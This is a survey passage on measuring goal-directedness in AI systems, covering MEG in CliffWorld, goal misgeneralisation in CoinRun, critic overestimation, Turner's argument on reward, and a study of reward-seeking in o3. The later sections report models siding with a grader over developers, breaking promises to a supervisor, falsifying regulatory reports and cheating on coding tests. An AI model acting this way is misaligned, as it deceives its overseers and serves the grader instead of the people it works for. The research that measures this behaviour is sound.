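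Suppose a mouse sees whether some cheese is on its left or right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best prediction comes from setting β to ln 2, which gives an 80% chance of going towards the cheese. The average log probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG, the difference between the two, is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

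MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utility function doesn't change the score, and that the score is zero if the system's decisions can't affect the utility. Because β can be negative, a system that always takes the worst option scores as high as one that always takes the best. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese therefore also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving such a mouse a negative score if the distinction matters.

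They also see an advantage over the causal test, because they don't have to label any variables as mechanisms. In their mouse example, Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent only if someone labels the position of the cheese as a mechanism, although the causal structure is the same either way. But without the distinction between mechanisms and other variables, the measure treats a fixed response to a signal the same as a policy that adapts.

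### When nobody knows the goal

If the goal is unknown, we can take the highest MEG over a class of utility functions, such as all functions of some chosen target variables. If the target has only two values, the system effectively either prefers one, prefers the other, or is indifferent. For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust it to improve the predictions. This search can miss the best utility function, so it gives only a lower bound on the highest MEG.

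They also prove that if a system's decisions carry no further information about a target once we know some intermediate variables, the system scores at least as high for those variables as for the target. The one-step actor affects the reward only through the state, so it must score at least as high for the state as for the reward.

An actor that always takes action 1 scores 0.69 for the state, the reward and the critic's prediction, so we can't tell from the measure which of them it pursues. If we impose the false table (0.9, 0.1), the actor takes action 0. The signed version of the measure then distinguishes the prediction (0.69) from the reward (−0.69), but the unsigned version still gives 0.69 for both.

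MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without entering the cliff squares along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one extra square upwards. The system gets a reward of 10 on a goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 elsewhere.

In one experiment, the system chose a growing share of its moves at random. With 10% random moves it scored 2.4 for the true reward, and with 50% it scored 0.20. When the utility function was instead chosen as part of the measurement, the scores were 26.1 and 2.9. The scores for the true reward were probably so much lower because a maximum entropy policy makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while this system made both at the same rate. A mediocre score for a known goal can therefore reflect the wrong model of errors as well as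 weak pursuit of the goal.

In the other experiment, the system always followed an optimal policy, but the researchers made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to four.

| Goal squares | MEG for the true reward | MEG with an unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward mostly falls as the goal gets wider, because a wider goal is easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence of a goal. The score for an unknown utility stays high because the system always heads for the nearest goal squares, which fits a utility that rewards only those squares. With a single goal square, the true reward scores 37.8, and since it is one of the candidates, the score for the unknown utility should be at least that high. The search found only 34.3, so the lower bound can fall short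 even in a small grid.

The result also depends on which variables we include. Every deterministic policy has the maximum score for its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little use in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. Leaving out the variable the system's goal depends on can make the score misleadingly low. The measure also covers only the situations a system encounters, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice sends them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that combining MEG with interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate true goals from ones that merely fit the behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard take this kind of dependence on the modeller's choices as a reason to deny that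 goal-directedness is objective.

### Pursuing the wrong goal or failing altogether

When a trained system does badly in a new environment, a behavioural measure helps distinguish whether it has lost its skills or is using them to pursue something else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) calls the second case goal misgeneralisation. It defines this as a case where the system gets little reward in the new environment and the agent mixture of Orseau and colleagues predicts its behaviour better than the device mixture does.

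They tested the definition on four kinds of behaviour in a 20 × 20 grid, where any accessible square could be the goal. As before, lower numbers mean better predictions.

| Behaviour | Agent | Device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random from an unfamiliar starting point | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
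| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The behaviours in the middle two rows miss the reward, but the method identifies only the first as goal-directed. The same calculation gives a probability for each possible goal, so an observer could work out that the system was heading for the goal's old position.

The test was easy because the researchers generated the trajectories from simple rules, such as taking the shortest path to a given square, instead of recording trained networks, and because the correct goal was always among the candidates. They acknowledge that in a realistic environment a sensible range of goals is hard to choose and the calculation soon becomes too large. They add that systems of several agents don't fit naturally into the framework. This is a problem for actor-critic systems. Langosco and colleagues found an actor and a critic that had learned different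 wrong goals in the game CoinRun, and a trajectory records only what the actor does.

### Goal-directedness in language models

Most of these measures treat poor performance as weak evidence of a goal, even if the system is doing its best. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate effort from ability. They define goal-directedness as

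GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

where R is the model's average performance, R₀ is the performance of random choices, and R_c is the best performance possible with the model's abilities. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If random towers average 15 cm, a model with this model's measuring skills could average 18 cm, and the model actually averages 17 cm, its goal-directedness is 2/3. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the skill it has.

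To estimate R_c, the researchers tested each skill separately. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement was off by about 10%. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower task in which the model made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of similar height and building towers while random events disrupted some moves.

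The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and used three to five blocks. Most models did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. All eight measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each only once. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a given arrangement but did no better than other models when it also had to choose the arrangement, so its score was low.

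The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests the measure reflects a stable property. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed. The researchers also had the Gemini models do the steps separately within one long conversation. The models usually did better this way than on the full task, so the length of the text doesn't fully explain the shortfall.

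The scores can still be too high or too low. A model that also makes little effort when its skills are tested separately will seem less able than it is, which makes its goal-directedness look too high. Scores can be too low because the measure covers only the goal in the prompt. A model whose training rewarded short answers may stop measuring early because it is pursuing brevity, and so get a low score even though it is strongly goal-directed. All eight models are now well behind current ones, so the ranking is out of date.

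Some researchers combine tests of behaviour with measurements inside the model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, navigate grids. Its moves became less accurate as the grids grew larger and had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just relying on a habit such as moving right.

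They then added a key. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model always fetched it and reached the goal. When they removed the door, the key had no use, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. About 97% of its moves were optimal, and 75% of the rest went towards the key. In another grid, two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in the same grid without a key.

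These results fit a model that places a little value on keys themselves, but they also fit one that values only the goal and wrongly predicts that it will need a key. Arghal and colleagues trained probes to read the model's internal activity. The probes recovered plans several moves long and a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. A move that looks like a failure to pursue the goal may therefore be sensible given an inaccurate map, and behaviour alone can't distinguish the two.

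Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, compared how people and five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose their own goals. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either kept using the first solution they found or performed surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved much alike. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) asks models how motivated they are to do various tasks, then compares their answers with the tasks the models choose and the effort they make. As the paper points out, a model may not be able to describe its own motivation in words.

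### Many rewards, one policy

Even if we knew exactly what a system would do in every situation, its goal could be unclear, because different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues describe two sources of this ambiguity, which Amin and Singh identified in research on inverse reinforcement learning. First, some rewards, such as a reward and its double, are equivalent in every environment. This ambiguity is harmless because such rewards rank all outcomes in the same order. Second, some rewards agree only in the environments we have observed. For example, we can't tell whether the actor-critic system seeks reward or state 1 until someone swaps the rewards of the two states. If the system always acts optimally, testing it in enough environments can remove this second ambiguity.

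But real systems make mistakes, and *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this creates a worse problem. The paper describes a person or machine as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the system's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R) and has to infer both p and R from it.

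They prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy. The proof takes one line, since p can be a planner that produces π whatever reward it receives. Among the pairs that fit every policy are:

- a planner that always follows π, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever action π takes and 0 for any other
- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever action π takes and 0 for any other

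Every pair (p, R) also behaves identically to an opposite pair, whose reward is −R and whose planner reverses the sign of any reward it is given and then plans as p does. For example, a chess player who tries to win and plays well makes the same moves as one who tries to lose but mistakes winning moves for losing ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't reject such pairs as contrived on the basis of their complexity, measured by the length of the shortest program that generates a pair. Any program that generates a pair (p, R) can also generate the policy, by applying p to R, and a few more lines turn the policy into one of the three pairs in the list. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than these three. The opposite of a sensible pair is also about as simple as the original.

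They also argue, though they can't prove it, that a sensible account of a human is considerably more complex than the pairs in the list. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. If so, favouring simplicity would lead an observer away from the right answer.

This doesn't matter if we only want to predict what the system will do, because all of the planner-reward pairs give the same policy. It matters when the planner might change or when someone wants to act on the system's goal. If engineers replaced a poor planner with a better one, a system with reward R and a system with reward −R would start to behave in opposite ways. Likewise, a machine that tried to help a person by maximising the wrong reward could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an observer can't rule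 out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

They conclude that an observer has to make assumptions about the planner or the reward that can't be derived from observation. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. The measures above also rely on such assumptions. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent takes the best action except for random mistakes, and MacDermott and colleagues assume that it is as random as its level of success allows. The mouse that chases cheese and the mouse that flees from it get identical scores, which is a small example of the ambiguity between R and −R.

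### When the planner and the values are separate parts

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees only a policy, but the engineers of an actor-critic system can inspect and edit both components. In the one-step system, the actor works as a planner and the critic's table takes the place of the reward. The test with the false table showed that the actor switches to whichever action has the larger entry, so it neither ignores the table nor minimises it. The engineers can therefore learn by experiment what an observer of a human would have to assume about the planner.

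The table can also narrow down the reward. If all we know is that the pair takes action 1, we can conclude only that state 1 earns reward at least as often as state 0. If we also know that the table is accurate and that the two actions lead to state 1 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, the entries give two equations:

0.8r₀ + 0.2r₁ = 0.2

0.2r₀ + 0.8r₁ = 0.8

The only solution is r₀ = 0 and r₁ = 1, which are the true probabilities of reward in the two states. A third state would give three unknowns but still only two equations, so many different rewards would fit the same table.

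The calculation also assumes that the table contains predictions of reward. An actor that picks the largest entry can follow any policy if someone fills in the table to match, for instance with 1 for the desired action and 0 for the other. This is the second pair in Armstrong and Mindermann's list, built as two physical parts. In a frozen system, the table (0, 1) produces the same action as (0.2, 0.8), and nothing in either table indicates what its numbers measure. Even an accurate (0.2, 0.8) is equally correct as a forecast of reward and as a forecast of state 1. Telling the two forecasts apart requires knowing how the critic learned its numbers, or swapping the rewards of the two states and letting it learn again.

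## Does the value component reveal what the system is trying to achieve?

The critic's table alone doesn't reveal the system's goal, because the numbers don't show what they measure. "Goal" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the reward the designers used in training, the critic's prediction, or whatever the actor's behaviour steers towards in new situations. All three agree while a well-trained system stays in its usual environment, but experiments can make any two of them differ.

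| Experiment | What it separates | Result in the one-step system |
|---|---|---|
| Change the reward: swap the rewards of the two states but freeze the critic's table | The reward and the critic's prediction | The actor still takes action 1, which has the higher prediction but now brings reward in only 20% of runs |
| Edit the critic: impose the table (0.9, 0.1) | The critic's prediction and what the actor pursues | The actor switches to action 0, so it does follow the prediction |
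| Move the target: after training, make action 0 the one that usually leads to state 1 | The reward and what the actor pursues | The actor still takes action 1, and reward comes in 20% of runs |

The one-step actor follows the critic because it reads the table before every choice. In most deep reinforcement learning systems, including language models trained with PPO, the critic only helps to train the actor. Editing the critic after training therefore has no effect on behaviour, which depends on what the actor learned.

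### CoinRun and the permeable wall

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues compared what an actor and a critic had learned from the same training. They used PPO to train networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 for collecting the coin, which also ends the level. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall.

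The researchers then put the coin in random places. The character generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently. This behaviour fitted at least two simple goals, moving right and reaching the end wall. To tell them apart, the researchers made the wall permeable. The character passed through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 runs in which it got that far.

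The critic's estimates didn't match this behaviour. In a typical run with the permeable wall, the estimate was highest when the character was just to the left of the wall. The researchers also averaged the critic's estimates over 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

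An actor that followed these estimates would have stopped at the wall, or returned to it after passing through. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value being at the wall, so the two had different proxies for the coin. They call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

The evidence about the actor is stronger than the evidence about the critic. Suppose the coin gives a reward of 10, and each step of delay reduces the value of that reward by 1%. An accurate forecast is 6.1 (10 × 0.99⁵⁰) when the coin is 50 steps away and 9.5 (10 × 0.99⁵) when it is five steps away. In training, the wall was a perfect sign that the coin was near, so a critic that relied on the wall made no errors. It also had no training data from beyond the wall, so its estimates there are extrapolations. The critic had learned to rely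 on an unreliable sign of reward, which isn't quite the same as having a goal.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) suggests why the two components might learn different things. Its example is a system that inspects parts on an assembly line. To act well, the system only needs to know whether to accept or reject the current part. To predict its total reward, it also needs to know how many parts are left. If each correct decision earns 1, a perfect inspector with two parts left will earn 2, and one with ten parts left will earn 10, but both should treat the current part the same way.

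Garcin and colleagues found a similar division in trained networks. They gave PPO's actor and critic separate networks instead of a shared one and tested them on Procgen, the game collection that includes CoinRun. The critic's features then carried 35% more information about which training level the system was in, and the actor's carried 20% less. Information linking one moment to the next rose by 324% in the critic's features and fell by 96% in the actor's. This fits the CoinRun result, since a critic has to track the distance to the end of the level, while an actor can do well by just moving right.

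### Later work on CoinRun

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) reproduced the actor's behaviour in *CoinRun*. They trained an actor on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, so the actor probably ran into most of its coins by accident. In one level, the character jumped repeatedly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

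In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues let PPO-trained systems in CoinRun ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Their findings suggested that the systems' internal states didn't represent the coin at all. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scored policies on a proxy reward not used in training, and found that policies that failed at the true goal were still skilled enough to pursue the proxy.

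None of these studies compared the actor with its critic at a permeable wall, and no one appears to have published a replication of that test. The evidence that the two components disagree therefore comes from a single set of experiments in one game. The actor's part in the disagreement is also easy to prevent. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the actor went for the coin far more reliably.

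### How an actor exploits its critic's errors

PPO trains the actor on the results of actions it has tried. Other algorithms train the actor directly on the critic's estimates, adjusting it towards actions the critic scores more highly. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) showed that this tends to make the estimates too high, because the search for the highest score favours actions that the critic overrates.

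This can happen even if the critic's estimate for every action is right on average. Suppose one of 11 actions is worth 0.8 and the other ten are worth 0.7 each. The critic's estimate for each action is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low.

- Half the time, the best action's estimate is 0.9. The actor takes it and gets 0.8.
- Half the time, the best action's estimate is 0.7. At least one of the other ten almost certainly has an estimate of 0.8 (the probability is 1,023/1,024), so the actor takes that one and gets 0.7.

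The critic's estimate for the chosen action averages about 0.85, but the actor gets only 0.75 on average. It would get 0.8 if it always took the best action.

An actor network changes gradually instead of jumping to the action with the highest estimate, so Fujimoto and colleagues gave a separate proof for this case. They compared two small policy changes of the same size, one that raises the critic's estimate as fast as possible and one that raises the true value as fast as possible. The first policy has an estimate at least as high as the second's and a true value no higher. If the critic doesn't underestimate the second policy on average, its estimate for the first must be at least as high as the first policy's true value, and will usually be higher.

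The critic's errors can build up because it learns partly from its own estimates. Its target for one state includes its estimate for the next, so an overestimate late in a run spreads to earlier states. If every step adds an overestimate of 0.1 and each step of delay reduces later amounts by 1%, the total overestimate is 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. A feedback loop also forms when the critic overrates a poor action, because the actor then takes that action more often and training strengthens the mistake.

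To see whether this happens in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues tested DDPG, a widely used algorithm of this type, on two simulated walking tasks. The critic's average estimate over 10,000 states was clearly higher than the reward the policy went on to earn in 1,000 episodes.

Their main remedy is to train two critics, Q₁ and Q₂, and use the lower of their two estimates in the learning target:

y = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

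Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the actor would take there, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose the second critic in the example makes errors of the same size as the first's, but independently. When the first critic's estimate for the chosen action is 0.9, the second's is 0.9 or 0.7, so the minimum averages 0.8. When the first critic's estimate is 0.8, the minimum averages 0.7. The overall average is 0.75, which equals the average value the actor gets. The actor still makes the wrong choice half the time, because it follows the first critic, but the inflated estimate no longer spreads to earlier states.

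In other cases the minimum is too low. With two actions, both worth 0.5, it averages 0.475. Fujimoto and colleagues prefer underestimates to overestimates because the actor tends to avoid underrated actions, so low estimates don't spread the way high ones do. In real systems the two critics learn from the same data and targets, so their errors aren't fully independent and the correction is less exact.

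The two-critic minimum is still standard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, teaches it as part of soft actor-critic, a popular later algorithm, and gives much the same reason for preferring low estimates to high ones. Researchers are still looking for better corrections. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) traces the overestimates to uncertainty in the critic's learning targets and lowers the targets according to how uncertain they are. In *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that both overestimates and underestimates can be useful, depending on the environment, and made the amount of bias adjustable. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of learning from fixed datasets, notes that rescaling a network's features or periodically resetting it may provide some of the same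 correction.

Fixed datasets make the problem worse. Suppose the data cover actions between 0 and 1, with rewards that rise steadily from 0 to 1. A critic that fits a straight line will predict a reward of 3 for action 3, which is outside the data. If the actor could try action 3, the real reward would correct the estimate. Without new data, the estimate stays uncorrected and the actor keeps shifting toward larger actions. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a case of this across 20 tasks. One method of adjusting actions to raise the critic's score got the highest critic scores of all the methods tested, but its actions were the least like those in the dataset and didn't perform well.

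A critic can also rank actions wrongly in familiar states. In a simulation of tumour treatment, *Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL* (2026) began with a policy that imitated a teacher whose dosing cured the tumour. After further training with soft actor-critic, the policy gave a low dose from the start and managed the disease indefinitely instead of curing it. The critic from this training rated the failed policy's action above the teacher's in 96% of states along the teacher's path to a cure.

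These failures are in effect unplanned versions of the experiment in which someone edits the critic. When the critic's estimates differ from the reward, an actor trained to raise those estimates follows them, so the estimates are a better guide to the behaviour of such systems than the reward is.

### Are the critic's values the system's preferences?

Some participants in online discussions among alignment researchers treat the critic as the part of the system that holds its values. The critic influences which behaviour becomes more likely during training, and in a system that plans, it also scores possible outcomes before the system acts. On this view, the actor will absorb the critic's peculiarities. For example, if the critic overrates blue diamonds, training will make the actor sensitive to blueness, and a sufficiently capable actor that finds blue paint might paint its diamonds blue.

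Others reply that an actor learns only from situations that have come up in training. A critic might give a very high score to making counterfeit money, but if the actor never does this in training, it never receives that score, so training doesn't reinforce counterfeiting. They compare this to heroin, which would strongly activate a person's reward system, yet most people who have never tried it don't want it. Someone who studied only the reward circuitry would get these people's preferences wrong.

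The heroin example can be read another way. A person who thinks about taking heroin may also imagine addiction and poverty, and the brain's equivalent of a critic may score those outcomes very low. The critic would then be responsible for the decision after all. Both sides accept that the critic guides learning, so they disagree mostly about how the actor behaves in situations its training didn't cover.

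Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes a similar argument about reward itself. Turner defines a reward optimiser as a system that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later learns that the button causes these changes, it has no particular reason to press the button, because training has strengthened computations about rubbish and not about the button.

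Turner argues that selecting systems that get a lot of reward need not produce systems that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If reward comes only from reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training equally favours seeking reward, the goal or red objects. A similar difficulty arises in inferring a system's reward from its behaviour, since many rewards fit the same behaviour. Turner's argument undermines the inference that a trained system must seek reward, but gives no reason to think that it won't.

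Turner accepts that some algorithms, such as value iteration, produce reward-maximisers. Value iteration updates a value for every state until the values settle, so a large reward anywhere raises the value of every state that leads to it. It is guaranteed to produce a reward-maximiser only if it covers every state, which a system in the real world can't do by trial and error. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, that don't use a model of the environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question prompted by the essay, cites the writer Gwern as arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments to settle the matter.

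Much of the disagreement depends on how the critic affects the actor. The table covers the case of a critic that wrongly gives a high score to an outcome that has never occurred.

| How the critic affects the actor | Effect of the wrong score |
|---|---|
| A planner uses the critic to score predicted outcomes | The planner pursues the outcome once its model predicts a way to reach it |
| Training moves the actor towards actions with higher estimates | The actor may move towards the outcome without ever having reached it |
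| Training uses the critic's estimate of the state that an action led to | None until the actor happens to reach the outcome, and then training strengthens the action that led there |
| Training subtracts the critic's estimate from the total reward received | None on average, even after the actor reaches the outcome |

The last row follows from a short calculation. Take the one-step actor that starts by choosing each action half the time and learns from the error R − v, where v is the critic's estimate. As in the earlier update rule, taking action 1 changes θ by half the error, and taking action 0 changes it by minus half the error. With a step size of 1, the average change is

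½ × ½(0.8 − v) − ½ × ½(0.2 − v) = 0.15

The estimate v cancels out of the actor's average update. A critic that predicts 0.5 and one that predicts 50 therefore push the actor towards action 1 by the same amount on average, though the second makes individual updates far noisier. In this design, the critic's values can't be the actor's preferences, because changing those values doesn't change which action the actor learns to favour.

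PPO normally combines received rewards with the critic's estimates of later states, so it falls between the last two rows and the critic's errors can affect the policy. Garcin and colleagues found that a separate critic tends to bias the actor's updates in ways that make the critic's own learning easier. Some extra training objectives improved the critic's predictions but biased the actor so much that it might never reach the best policy. These findings resemble the hypothetical case of a critic that steers its actor towards predictable outcomes. A direct test of the dispute, however, would require raising a critic's estimate for one kind of object during training and checking whether the actor came to pursue that kind of object in new places.

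*Two notions of a goal*, an essay that discusses Turner's claim, distinguishes success metrics from target states. A success metric is used to judge behaviour during learning, while a target state is what the learned behaviour steers towards. Once training stops, only the target state still guides the system, whereas an animal or program that keeps learning has both kinds of goal. Reward and the critic's estimates are success metrics, and they may also be target states, depending on what the actor learned.

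Training history can matter as much as the final reward. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train 108 systems to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Most of them then had a second stage of training with a different object. The researchers placed each system in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They gave every object a score s for each system and modelled the probability of choosing object A over object B as

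1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

so that scores of 2 and 1 give a 73% chance of choosing A. The scores correctly predicted which object a system would choose more often in 89.73% of pairs that the researchers hadn't used to calculate them. The systems therefore had fairly consistent preferences even between objects they had never seen together.

Preferences from the first stage often persisted. A system could still favour the shape of its first object after the second stage, even when that shape was irrelevant to the new goal. An accurate critic for the second stage would predict no reward for reaching the first object, so its estimates wouldn't reveal this preference.

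### Reward-seeking in language models

Turner's argument is weaker for language models than for the robot with the button. A language model learns from text what rewards and graders are before reinforcement learning begins. It may therefore already have computations about reward, which reinforcement learning can strengthen. Turner noted that the original essay didn't analyse the effects of such pretraining.

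*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests whether language models act on their beliefs about what a grader rewards. A grader is the program or model that scores a language model's output. When the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that seeks its approval behaves just like one that pursues the developers' aims. The researchers distinguished the two motives by changing the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards.

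They did this by fine-tuning the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what the grader rewards. The documents never showed an AI acting on this information. Changing one belief wasn't enough, because a model told that the grader prefers a certain coding style might infer that users prefer it too. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. In one, the grader G preferred a feature f and another party D, such as the users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred its opposite. In the other, the preferences were reversed. They measured

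grader gap = rate of f when G prefers f and D doesn't − rate of f when D prefers f and G doesn't

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. On the other three sets of tasks, the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader. The researchers attribute this to that model's weak training.

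They then studied four stages of a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of o3, an older OpenAI model, with no safety training. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports results on 14 sets of coding tasks. The gap in favour of the grader grew from early to late training. Gaps between pairs of other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, so the later models hadn't just become more responsive to everyone's wishes.

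In another test, with higher stakes, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to complete its task. The researchers recorded how often it broke the promise.

| Training stage | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

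For the coding features, the researchers compared log-odds, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move closer to that limit. In log-odds, the late gap in the promise test is ln(0.87/0.13) − ln(0.09/0.91), or about 4.2, and the early gap is about 0.7. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

Training that rewarded cheating on programming tests also increased the gap. For gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, the average gap on one coding feature rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, it rose from 2 to 15. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained both cheating models independently and already judged that gpt-oss-120b had learned to cheat more strongly.

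These experiments show that a model's beliefs about the grader's rule affect its behaviour, but not that the model values approval for its own sake. As Højmark and colleagues point out, it might instead seek approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. Convincing a model that the grader's verdict no longer affects anything could help narrow the possibilities, because a model that sought approval only as a means would then have no reason to follow the grader's preferences.

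The study also doesn't directly test for Turner's reward optimiser. In the promise test, the late model finished its task when it believed the grader rewarded this, so it didn't have to choose between reward and the task. One transcript that the researchers picked out comes closer. A user asked for a random odd number, while stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. The main results come from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the fine-tuning may have changed more than the intended beliefs. The researchers checked whether the trend arose because later models absorbed or recalled the documents better, and concluded that it didn't.

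### Finding values inside a network

Researchers can also look for value estimates in a network's internal activity, but finding one doesn't prove that the network uses it. When Garcin and colleagues separated the actor from the critic, information about the value of the current state rose by 37% in the actor's features and 41% in the critic's, even though training no longer required the actor's network to predict value.

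An actor network can carry information about value because value often depends on something the actor needs for other reasons. If a CoinRun actor tracks its distance from the end of the level, a probe can learn to convert that distance into expected reward. The actor may use the distance only to time its jumps, with the conversion happening only in the probe. Failing to find a representation can be more informative than finding one. If the CoinRun systems that Trinh and colleagues studied really didn't represent the coin, they couldn't have been pursuing it.

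Changing the internal activity is a better test than reading it. Højmark and colleagues describe how Anthropic did this with its model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could use probes to detect from the model's activity whether an environment was easy to exploit for reward, and this distinction became stronger during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. The representation therefore affects what the model does, but this doesn't establish that the model values the grader's approval, since a model that only wanted to do its task well might also use information about how others will judge the result.

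A comparable experiment on an actor would lower the internal estimate for one route and change nothing else. If the actor then took another route, the estimate would be guiding its choice. The experimenter would still have to move the coin to find out whether the estimate was of reaching the coin or reaching the wall.
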